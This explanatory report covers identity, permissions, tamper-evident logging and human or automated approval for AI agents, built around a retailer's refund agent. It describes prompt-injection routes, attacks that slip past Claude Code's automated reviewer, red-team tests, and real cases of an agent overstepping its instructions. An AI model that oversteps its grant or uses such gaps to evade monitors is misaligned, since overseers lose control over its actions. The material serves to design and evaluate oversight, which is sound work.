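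OAuth 2.0 is a widely used protocol that lets one program use another service without receiving anyone's password. An authorisation server issues a token, a piece of data that the program presents with each request. The token lists what the program may do as "scopes", which are often as broad as "issue refunds". For finer limits, such as a refund of one amount on one order, NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests. Ordinary "bearer" tokens work for whoever presents them. Another extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the program that requested it, so a copied token is useless without the key.

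An OAuth server has to identify the program asking for a token. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, provides this identity for running programs. The platform verifies a program when it starts and issues it a short-lived identity document, so nobody has to store a password in the program's files. SPIFFE establishes that the caller is the refund agent but doesn't limit what the agent may do, so an organisation also needs something like OAuth to convey its permissions. In its response to NIST, the identity firm SpruceID proposed a similar division between a lasting identity tied to the organisation and short-lived capabilities for each task.

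Many agents pass parts of a task to other agents. Attenuation is the rule that an agent can pass on only a subset of its own rights. If R₀ is the set of rights in the refund agent's credential, and each agent along a chain passes rights to the next, then:

R₀ ⊇ R₁ ⊇ R₂ ⊇ …

Suppose the refund agent asks an image-checking agent whether a photograph shows a broken kettle. The refund agent can pass on a credential that only allows the image-checking agent to read that one photograph. If hidden text in the photograph manipulates the image-checking agent, that agent still has no permission to pay anyone.

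A type of token called a Macaroon can enforce this rule cryptographically, without a call to a central server. Any holder can add a restriction by using the old signature to compute a new one that covers it, then passing on only the new signature. The recipient can't recover the old signature from the new one, so it can add further restrictions but can't remove any.

Attenuation limits what each agent in a chain may do but does not ensure that the agent understands the purpose of its task. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents which comply with any request short of a clear violation can pass a misunderstanding down the chain, each acting as an "unthinking router". They want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to verify them. Long chains are also hard to build with current tools. The software company WorkOS tells readers whose designs depend on long chains to expect to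 "pioneer".

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Suppose a fraudster contacts the retailer about a $20 order and adds, "Please also refund order 5120, which arrived damaged." An accomplice placed order 5120 for $190 and still has the goods, which are in perfect condition. The refund agent may refund any order, the amount is under the $200 limit, and the money would go back to the card used for the purchase. The refund therefore meets every payment limit in the grant, even though the fraudster has no right to claim on that order.

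A credential that names the customer prevents this. The policy decision point denies the request because order 5120 belongs to somebody else. The check doesn't help if the accomplice, who owns the order, writes in personally and lies about the damage, because owners are allowed to ask for refunds. Only better judgement about the claim, or a later audit, can catch that lie.

Attempts to protect credentials can create new confused deputies. A common design keeps credentials away from the agent by routing its requests through a proxy, an intermediary that adds them. If the proxy adds a credential to any request the agent makes, an attacker who controls the agent can use the credential without stealing it. Thakker observes that a proxy concentrates an agent's authority rather than removing it. The proxy therefore needs a separate identity for each agent, narrow permissions and a list of approved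 destinations. If several agents share one credential behind the proxy, they also can't be told apart in the logs.

Confused deputies are hard to detect because the records look normal. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies, which describes an agent with excessive permissions acting under a trusted identity, whose audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection". At the retailer, the trace would show a valid agent, a valid order and a valid payment, so a reviewer would see the problem only if the trace also recorded who made the request.

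### NIST's design tenets

NIST is trying to turn these techniques into a common design. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) uses commercial products to demonstrate security standards. On 5 February 2026, the centre published a concept paper for comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and it accepted responses until 2 April. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*, the project covers agents that use tools to take actions and excludes systems that consist only of a language model.

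NIST's Ryan Galluzzo told an industry conference that the centre normally starts such projects when the standards are more mature. He said the response was around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents favoured adapting existing standards than replacing them. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST in a separate submission on agent security that the identity and access layer was "still maturing in its use and deployment".

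Ten tenets followed on 27 October, in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes their combined requirements:

- Each agent has an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
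- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The system keeps what an agent is permitted to do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, captures its actions.

NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI" because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to. The tenets apply to ordinary business agents, including one that handles refunds.

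Biometric Update explains that an organisation needs to combine four tenets to stop a confused deputy: delegation, least privilege (giving a program only the permissions its task requires), separation of policy from the agent, and deterministic access decisions, which always give the same answer to the same request. The retailer's defence against the claim on order 5120 uses all four. The credential records the customer the agent is acting for and covers one order, the rule sits outside the agent, and a comparison of names produces the decision.

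NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Consumer agents are especially difficult because a shop can't control the identity of a customer's agent. NIST notes that such an agent may be hard to tell from a person, especially if it uses the customer's password, and that work on credentials for these agents is at an early stage. The refund agent could soon be negotiating with a customer's agent whose authority it can't verify. NCCoE plans to test the tenets in enterprise and consumer demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with example systems. The tenets are a well-informed specification, but NIST has no results from its own laboratory yet.

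### What credentials leave unsolved

Zhou and Zhang reviewed research from 2024 to 2026 on writing policies, identifying agents, enforcing limits on actions and controlling the flow of information. They report no experiments of their own, but identify several ways in which an agent can exceed its authority even when each component works correctly.

A restriction can disappear between the written policy and the credential. Suppose the grant allows refunds of up to $200 to the original card, but the authorisation server issues a token with the scope "issue refunds". The payment system may verify the token perfectly and still pay $500 to a new account, because nothing in the token forbids it. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as:

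α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, and ℰ(M(P)) is everything those controls would let an agent do. The function α translates those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The condition holds when the controls allow nothing outside the policy. The retailer can test this by attempting a $201 refund, a second refund on one order and a payment to a new account, and confirming that the payment system rejects each one. Watching the agent work normally is a weaker test, since an excessive permission may go unused for months.

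Least privilege is also harder to apply when the agent chooses its own method. For a goal g, let Π_q(g) be the plans that reach an acceptable quality q, A(π) the permissions that plan π needs, and G the permissions already granted. The agent should look for a plan such that:

π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

The refund agent might judge a damage claim from the photograph and the order record, or it might send the customer's full purchase history to an outside fraud-analysis service. If both methods are accurate enough, the second exposes personal data for no benefit. A system that grants whatever permissions the chosen plan needs would still allow access to the full history if the agent chose the second method. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent first look for a plan within its existing permissions and request more only if it finds none.

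A customer's message can be evidence that a kettle is broken, but it cannot authorise a $450 refund, even if the customer claims that a supervisor approved one. It is clear from the original message that the approval is only the customer's claim, but this may be lost when another agent summarises the case as "kettle broken, $450 refund approved". Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each claim to its source and recording which decisions that source may influence. Preserving those links when an agent combines or rewrites several sources remains a research problem. The safe course for the retailer is to accept approvals only from the approval system rather than from text.

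Separate credentials can also add up to more than the grant allows. If the refund agent gives two helpers permission to make the same $60 refund, each can stay within its limit while the customer receives $120. Attenuation does not prevent this because it only keeps each helper's rights within the parent's, so the payment system also needs a cap on the helpers' combined refunds. Cancelling a credential also does not recall a payment request that the agent has already submitted.

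Tools can change after a manager approves them. An address-checking service might start forwarding customers' details to another company without changing its name or inputs. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which list the data a tool may send and the changes it may make, so that software can check these against the permissions granted. An incomplete contract would give false reassurance, and outside suppliers may not let customers inspect how their services work.

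### Fixed rules and rules that interpret context

Some researchers want a model to help decide permissions, because nobody can write a rule for every task in advance, and organisations that try often grant broad access to avoid constant interruptions. Zhou and Zhang describe one approach in which the authorisation server issues a token whose scopes match the meaning of the agent's task. Other systems predict which data a user would be willing to share. A model given the task "customer asks where parcel is" could withhold the refund permission that a fixed role would leave available.

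A policy that relies on the model to choose a token's scope has the same weakness as an instruction in a prompt, because a misleading message can defeat it. Cryptography can prevent anyone from widening a token after the server issues it, but it can't show that the model chose the right scope. If a message leads the model to classify a delivery question as a refund request, the server will sign a valid token for the wrong task.

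Fixed rules can be too blunt, and they can't settle matters of judgement. They are still the better choice for the outer boundary, because the retailer can read them, test them at the limits and expect the same result each time. A model can then narrow the permissions inside that boundary for each case, so that the agent may take only actions that the rules allow and the model considers appropriate.

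With this arrangement, a model that wrongly permits a refund can't authorise more than the fixed rules allow, but one that wrongly refuses causes delay and extra work. If it unnecessarily sends 1% of the retailer's 10,000 monthly refunds to staff, and each approval costs $1, the retailer spends an extra $100 a month. The check covers this cost if it stops two bad refunds of average size each month. This estimate excludes the cost of running the model and the annoyance to customers.

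Wider permissions will occasionally be justified, as when a faulty product leads to hundreds of legitimate claims above $200. The model may point this out, but the finance controller should make the change. Progent, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, similarly requires approval before a policy expands. The controller could also agree an exception beforehand, such as a $300 limit for products on an official recall list, provided that the agent can't edit the list.

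## Logs and records of what agents do

A payment system can enforce the $200 limit perfectly and still pay hundreds of small refunds that customers didn't deserve. To find them, the retailer needs a record of each case from which it can tell what happened, on whose authority, whether the decision was right, and whether the agent's level should change. Ordinary software logs mostly record only what happened. Engineers keep them to work out why a program crashed or ran slowly, which doesn't require knowing who authorised a payment or whether a kettle was really broken.

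### A complete record of one refund

The table shows a record of the $60 kettle refund under the Level 3 grant. The last column matters because the agent should supply as little of its own record as possible.

| Question | Field | Entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Trace ID | 7f3a91 | Retailer's platform |
| | Request | Message and photograph, 12 November 2026, 10:41 | Customer chat system |
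| | Steps | Every model call and tool call, with times | Software that runs the agent |
| | Proposal | Refund $60, "arrived broken" | Refund agent |
| | Result | $60 paid to original card at 10:43, payment 88310 | Payment system |
| On whose authority? | Agent and customer | Refund agent, for the owner of order 4471 | Authorisation server |
| | Grant | Level 3, up to $200, ends 30 April 2027 | Register of grants |
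| | Decision | Allow, under version 8 of the payment rule; no approval required | Policy decision point |
| Was it right? | Evidence | Order record and refund policy as they stood at 10:42 | Order and policy systems |
| | Audit | Correct, checked 19 November | Finance controller's staff |
| | Later events | No complaint or reversed payment after 60 days | Customer service and payment system |
| Should the level change? | Versions | Model requested, model that replied, prompt and tools | Software that runs the agent |
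| | Case type | Damaged goods, domestic order | Order system |
| | Intervention | None | Staff console |

Most refunds would have no audit entry, since staff check only a sample. The record includes copies of the order and the policy because both can change before an auditor looks at them.

The log needs separate entries for what the agent proposed and what happened, so that the raw success rate counts a mistake even if an approver corrected it. The log must also include cases that the agent refused or handed to staff. If the agent passes on the 2,000 hardest of 10,000 requests, an error rate calculated from the other 8,000 covers only the easier work. Requests that the payment system blocked belong in the log too, because a run of attempted $450 refunds is a warning even though no money moved.

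The model that replies may differ from the one the retailer requested, because a supplier can direct a general name such as "gpt-4o" to a particular dated version, as Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains. Under a clause in its grant, the refund agent returns to Level 2 when the model changes. The retailer can't apply that clause if its log records only the general name.

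### How a trace links the steps

A trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, such as a model call or an order lookup, with its start time, end time and outcome. All the spans in a task share a trace ID, and each one also carries the ID of the span that triggered it. From these IDs, software can rebuild the refund as a tree:

- The refund agent handles the request.
  - A model call chooses to look up the order.
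  - A tool call reads order 4471.
  - The image-checking agent examines the photograph.
    - A model call judges whether the kettle is broken.
  - A model call chooses to refund $60.
  - A tool call requests the payment.
    - The payment system checks the request and pays.

If the kettle turns out to be intact, an auditor can see that the mistake began with the image-checking agent, so a new prompt for the refund agent would not fix it.

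Each request has to carry the IDs. When the agent calls the payment system, its software attaches the trace ID and the current span's ID in a standard format called W3C Trace Context. The payment system copies the trace ID into its own span and records the agent's span as the parent. If it does not use the IDs, the retailer gets two unconnected records. Greptime describes this as a common problem with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, where the agent produces one trace and the tool's server produces another. Any program can copy a trace ID, so the payment system still needs the agent's credential to establish who is calling.

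OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, standardises these records. Its conventions for generative AI set common field names so that one supplier's tools can read traces from another's. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's ID and version, the conversation, and the models requested and used. Another convention lets an evaluator attach a score to a trace, which the finance controller's staff could use to record their audit verdicts. The agent fields don't cover the grant, the policy decision or the approver, so the retailer has to define fields for those itself.

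The conventions are usable but unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still labelled "Development", and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. Field names have also changed. Greptime notes that version 1.37 replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", but older tools keep producing the old names unless someone switches them over. A retailer that searches six months of traces under one name could unknowingly miss traces that use the other, so each record should state which version of the conventions it follows.

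Adopting the conventions does not guarantee a full trace. Wang points out that spans appear only if the software running the agent produces them, and that they do not reveal a model's private reasoning. Engineers also commonly keep only a fraction of traces to save money. That is reasonable for measuring speed, but the retailer should keep a trace of every refund because it can't know in advance which ones a customer will dispute or an auditor will select.

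### Why the payment system's record is better evidence

The refund agent can report a payment that never went through. The payment system's entry is more reliable because it comes from the component that moved the money, and the agent can't edit it. For the same reasons, a code repository is the best record of what an agent changed, and a mail server is the best record of what it sent.

The retailer can use the two records to check each other. Once a day, software matches the agent's traces against the payment system's entries by refund identifier and looks for three kinds of mismatch:

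- **A refund in the traces but not in the payment system.** The payment failed, and the agent may have told the customer otherwise.
- **A refund in the payment system but not in the traces.** Either the logging failed or another program used the agent's credential.
- **Different amounts.** The agent may have paid twice, or someone may have altered a record.

A refund with no trace is the most urgent case, because money has left the account and nobody can explain why. Software can run this comparison on all 10,000 refunds a month, so sampling is unnecessary.

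Even when the records match, an auditor has to use the message, the photograph and the order to judge whether the customer deserved the money.

### Detecting altered entries with a hash chain

Anyone who can edit the log can hide a theft. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by giving each entry a digest, a short code that a mathematical function computes from the entry and the digest before it:

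dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, dᵢ is its digest, and ‖ means "joined to". H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a code of fixed length. The logging software works as follows:

1. It starts from an agreed value, d₀.
2. It joins the first entry to d₀, computes the digest d₁ and stores it with the entry.
3. It joins the second entry to d₁, computes d₂, and continues in the same way.
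4. To check the log later, an auditor recomputes every digest from the start and compares the results with the stored ones.

To illustrate the effect, consider a toy function that starts from zero and, for each refund, multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the refund in dollars and keeps the last two digits. Suppose an employee changes the first refund from $60 to $20 to hide an overpayment.

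| Entry | Refund | Stored digest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60, changed to $20 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | $25 | 45 | 65 |
| 3 | $140 | 55 | 95 |

The auditor's recomputed digests no longer match the stored ones from the first entry onwards. Changes can easily go undetected with the toy function, since a $160 refund would give the same first digest as a $60 one. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same digest.

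An employee with full control of the log could still change the first entry and then replace every later digest to match. They could also delete the most recent entries, which would leave a shorter but valid chain. The retailer can catch both by regularly copying the latest digest to a system the employee can't alter, such as one belonging to the finance controller. If it copies the digest every hour, the employee could still change up to an hour's entries undetected.

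A hash chain shows that the entries an auditor reads are those the software originally wrote. It does not prove that the entries are true or that the log is complete. If the image-checking agent recorded an intact kettle as broken, the chain preserves the false entry, and a refund that nobody logged leaves no gap. An audit can find a false entry, and the daily comparison with the payment system can find a missing refund.

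### What providers and customers can't see

A company that supplies a model sees only part of what its customers' agents do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But Anthropic couldn't reliably group requests into sessions. It also couldn't see later reviews in a customer's own systems, tell whether financial trades had gone through, or distinguish real actions from tests.

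The 73% figure also shows how hard it is to reconstruct oversight afterwards. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to infer from context whether a person was involved, and manual checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound. But the estimates also leave out later reviews that Anthropic couldn't see, so the true share could be higher or lower. The retailer can avoid this problem by having its approval system record each approval as it happens.

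Anthropic could see whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of turns. This increase suggests that many experienced users were watching and stepping in when necessary, although Anthropic notes that harder tasks could also explain it. If Anthropic had logged only approvals, experienced users would have seemed to be supervising less.

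Because of these gaps, the retailer can't count on its model supplier to notice fraud. If someone repeats a trick in 500 separate conversations, the supplier may see only 500 ordinary refund requests. Only the retailer can connect them, for example by noticing that the refunds went to the same few cards.

If the retailer instead buys a refund agent that a vendor runs on its own servers, the vendor holds the model calls, prompts and version history, while the retailer may see only the agent's answers and a dashboard. The retailer's payment system still records what the agent paid, but the retailer can't tell why, or whether the vendor changed the model last week. The contract should therefore require the vendor to give the retailer a trace of every case in a documented format, carry the retailer's trace IDs through the vendor's system, and notify the retailer of changes.

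According to *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, Anthropic introduced three interfaces on 11 August that give customers full transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on developers' own machines. Hyrax objects that the transcripts can't confirm whether anyone properly granted the access the agent used. No activity log could confirm this alone, so the refund record also draws on the register of grants and the authorisation server.

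### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it at work.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
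| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those fields are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention tamper evidence.

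The retention duties apply only to logs under a company's control. artificialintelligenceact.eu shows this condition for providers in Article 19, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the same condition for deployers. A deployer whose vendor keeps all the logs may therefore comply while holding none. Other duties partly fill this gap, since providers must tell deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs and must give the authorities access on request, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection blog. A deployer that wants the vendor's traces for its own decisions should still secure them by contract.

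The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites the late preparation of technical standards as one reason.

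Two of those standards concern logging. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. Its European companion, prEN 18229-1, would connect it to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that a company following the harmonised European standard would be presumed to comply with the law. In June 2026, Smith reported that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gives June 2027 as the planned date for European publication of the international standard, less than six months before the first duties apply. Companies that need to build logging before publication will have to work from drafts.

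A refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk class, since retail refunds aren't among the listed fields. Six months is still a useful minimum, but the retailer needs longer. The Level 3 grant runs from 1 November to 30 April, and the managers who decide whether to renew it will want evidence from the whole period. Customers can also dispute an April refund in June. Keeping the structured fields for a year would cover both the renewal decision and these disputes.

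### Storage, privacy and surveillance

Storing records of short tasks is cheap. If each refund produces 20 kilobytes of text and one 3-megabyte photograph, 10,000 refunds a month produce about 30 gigabytes, almost all of it photographs. Basic cloud storage at $0.025 per gigabyte would hold that for less than $1 a month, although systems that make traces searchable cost more.

Long tasks are different because an agent usually sends the whole conversation so far with each model call. If each of n calls adds k tokens (the units of text that a model processes), a log that stores every input in full holds:

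k × n(n + 1) ÷ 2 tokens

If a coding agent makes 200 calls and adds 1,000 tokens each time, logging the full context at every call takes 20.1 million tokens. Storing each message once and referring back to it cuts this to 200,000, about 99% less, without losing any information.

Protecting privacy without losing evidence is harder. Customers' messages contain addresses and sometimes details of illness or debt. Partly for this reason, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* require any tool that can capture prompts and replies to let users switch capture off. Greptime describes three options. The retailer can leave capture off, which is the default. It can store the text in the trace, where everyone with access to traces can read it. Or it can store the text separately, with its own access rules, and put only a link in the trace.

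With capture off, nobody can check whether the kettle was broken, so the retailer needs the separate store. It can limit the harm by giving access only to auditors and the staff who handle disputes, and by deleting most messages after 90 days while keeping those from audited or disputed cases. Deleting messages will make a fault discovered in the fifth month harder to investigate. Automatically removing names and card numbers also helps, but software that removes too much may delete the sentence that manipulated the agent. The logging software should nevertheless always remove passwords and access keys, because copying a leaked key into the log exposes it again.

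Deleting a message breaks a hash chain if the message is stored in the chain. The usual solution is to put only a digest of the message in the chain and keep the message elsewhere, so that the retailer can delete it without breaking the chain. Someone could still guess a short message and test whether its digest matches, so the software should add a random value to the message before computing the digest, and delete that value along with the message.

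Logs also record the people who work with the agent. The refund team's entries show how long each approver spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the agent. A manager could use that information to find approvals given without thought, but could also use it to rank staff by speed. Approvers who expect to be ranked this way will work faster and ask fewer questions, so their approvals become a weaker check on the agent. Transcripts of coding sessions are even more intrusive, because they contain whatever a developer typed while working out a problem.

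The retailer can reduce this risk by replacing approvers' names with codes in routine reports and letting only the finance controller's staff look up a name, for a documented reason such as suspected fraud. It should also tell staff in writing what the logs are for and rule out their use in performance reviews. Employment is one of the high-risk fields in the EU's AI Act, so an AI system that used these logs to evaluate staff could be classed as high-risk, even though the refund agent is not.

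## Approval by people and by automated reviewers

At Level 2, an approver sees each refund before the retailer pays it. Approval is meant to catch mistakes that the payment rules can't detect, such as a refund for a "broken" kettle that looks intact in the photograph. An audit might find the same mistake a week later, after the retailer has paid the refund.

Approval stops a mistake only if the approver notices it and rejects the refund. To notice it, the approver needs attention, which fades over a long run of correct cases, and time to open the photograph and the order. The approver also needs more information than a line such as "Refund $60, arrived broken", and must be free to refuse. If every rejection leads to an angry customer and a question from the manager, approvers will tend to approve even when they have doubts.

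A log of 10,000 approvals records 10,000 clicks, but not how many bad refunds the approvers would have stopped. The earlier estimate that approval pays for itself at 167 serious errors a month assumed that approvers catch every error. If they catch half, the break-even point rises to 333.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it against other information. Psychologists documented it in aviation long before language models existed. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that their instruments were always right.

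Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six. They still responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 against 83.68. The aid improved average performance but made people worse at catching its mistakes, which is the job an organisation gives to an approver.

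Medical experiments found the same pattern. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, so these figures don't predict error rates in a hospital, but they suggest that the retailer can't solve the problem just by appointing senior approvers.

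The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
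- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The article sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. Requiring awareness is also a weak protection, since Skitka's students knew the aid made mistakes and followed it anyway. The list is a useful specification for an approval screen, even for a refund agent that isn't high-risk, provided the retailer also tests whether its approvers catch errors.

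### People compared with an automated reviewer

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked its user to approve many of its commands. Its "auto mode" replaces most of those requests with an automated reviewer. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default and published its evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

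| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped 937 commands, including 800 that the testers did not stop, and that the testers stopped 6 that auto mode missed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Adding a person to an automated reviewer achieves little if that person is already clicking through prompts.

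The testers' rate of stopping dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual permission requests. The comparison doesn't measure how well people detect harm, because a developer may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

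Other research offers reasons for the high approval rate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and found that user review contributed to the incident in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

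### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, describes the steps:

1. Fixed rules run first. They let harmless actions through, such as reading a file, and can block others or send them to a person.
2. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the results that tools return.
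3. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, answers yes or no. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons about the case and decides.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the process.

The reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanations because a persuasive one, such as "the user already approved this", could lead to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive tool results, which could contain hostile text from a web page. Without this information, the reviewer can't always trace a detail to its source. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job, for example, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

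In auto mode, the user can authorise some risky actions but not others. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can override a "soft" denial by asking for that exact action. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code, but a direct instruction to do so does. A "hard" denial, which by default covers sending code or secrets to outsiders, applies whatever the user asks. To go ahead, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

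An individual developer can add exceptions that override an organisation's soft denials. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic therefore recommends fixed rules that block them before the reviewer is involved. The $200 limit in the retailer's payment system is a similar rule.

Adding the second stage of review reduces needless interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

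The retailer couldn't copy this design unchanged. A Claude Code user can normally authorise the work, so the reviewer can treat the user's messages as instructions. The refund agent receives messages from customers, who can't authorise a payment, so the retailer's reviewer would have to rely on the grant for permission. It would also need to examine the photograph, which could contain hidden instructions.

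Replacing the retailer's approvers with an automated reviewer would also move the agent from Level 2 to Level 3, or to Level 4 if nobody audits a random sample. The grant should record this as an expansion of authority, even though the reviewer still checks every refund.

### How strong the evidence for auto mode is

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

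This comparison was not randomised. Developers may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The model's grades may also be wrong. The comparison includes only flagged sessions, so if the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share falls without any improvement in safety.

In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo had withheld some attacks from Anthropic for the second round. Among these, the improved version caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. This suggests that the improvement extends to attacks Anthropic had not seen. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses,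 so the 7% figure does not measure the miss rate in everyday use.

Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance and is little evidence of how well the reviewer works.

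The study of 1,053 testers is the strongest evidence, but Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so someone protecting their employer's database might check more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% is more informative than the average, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the study, which matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

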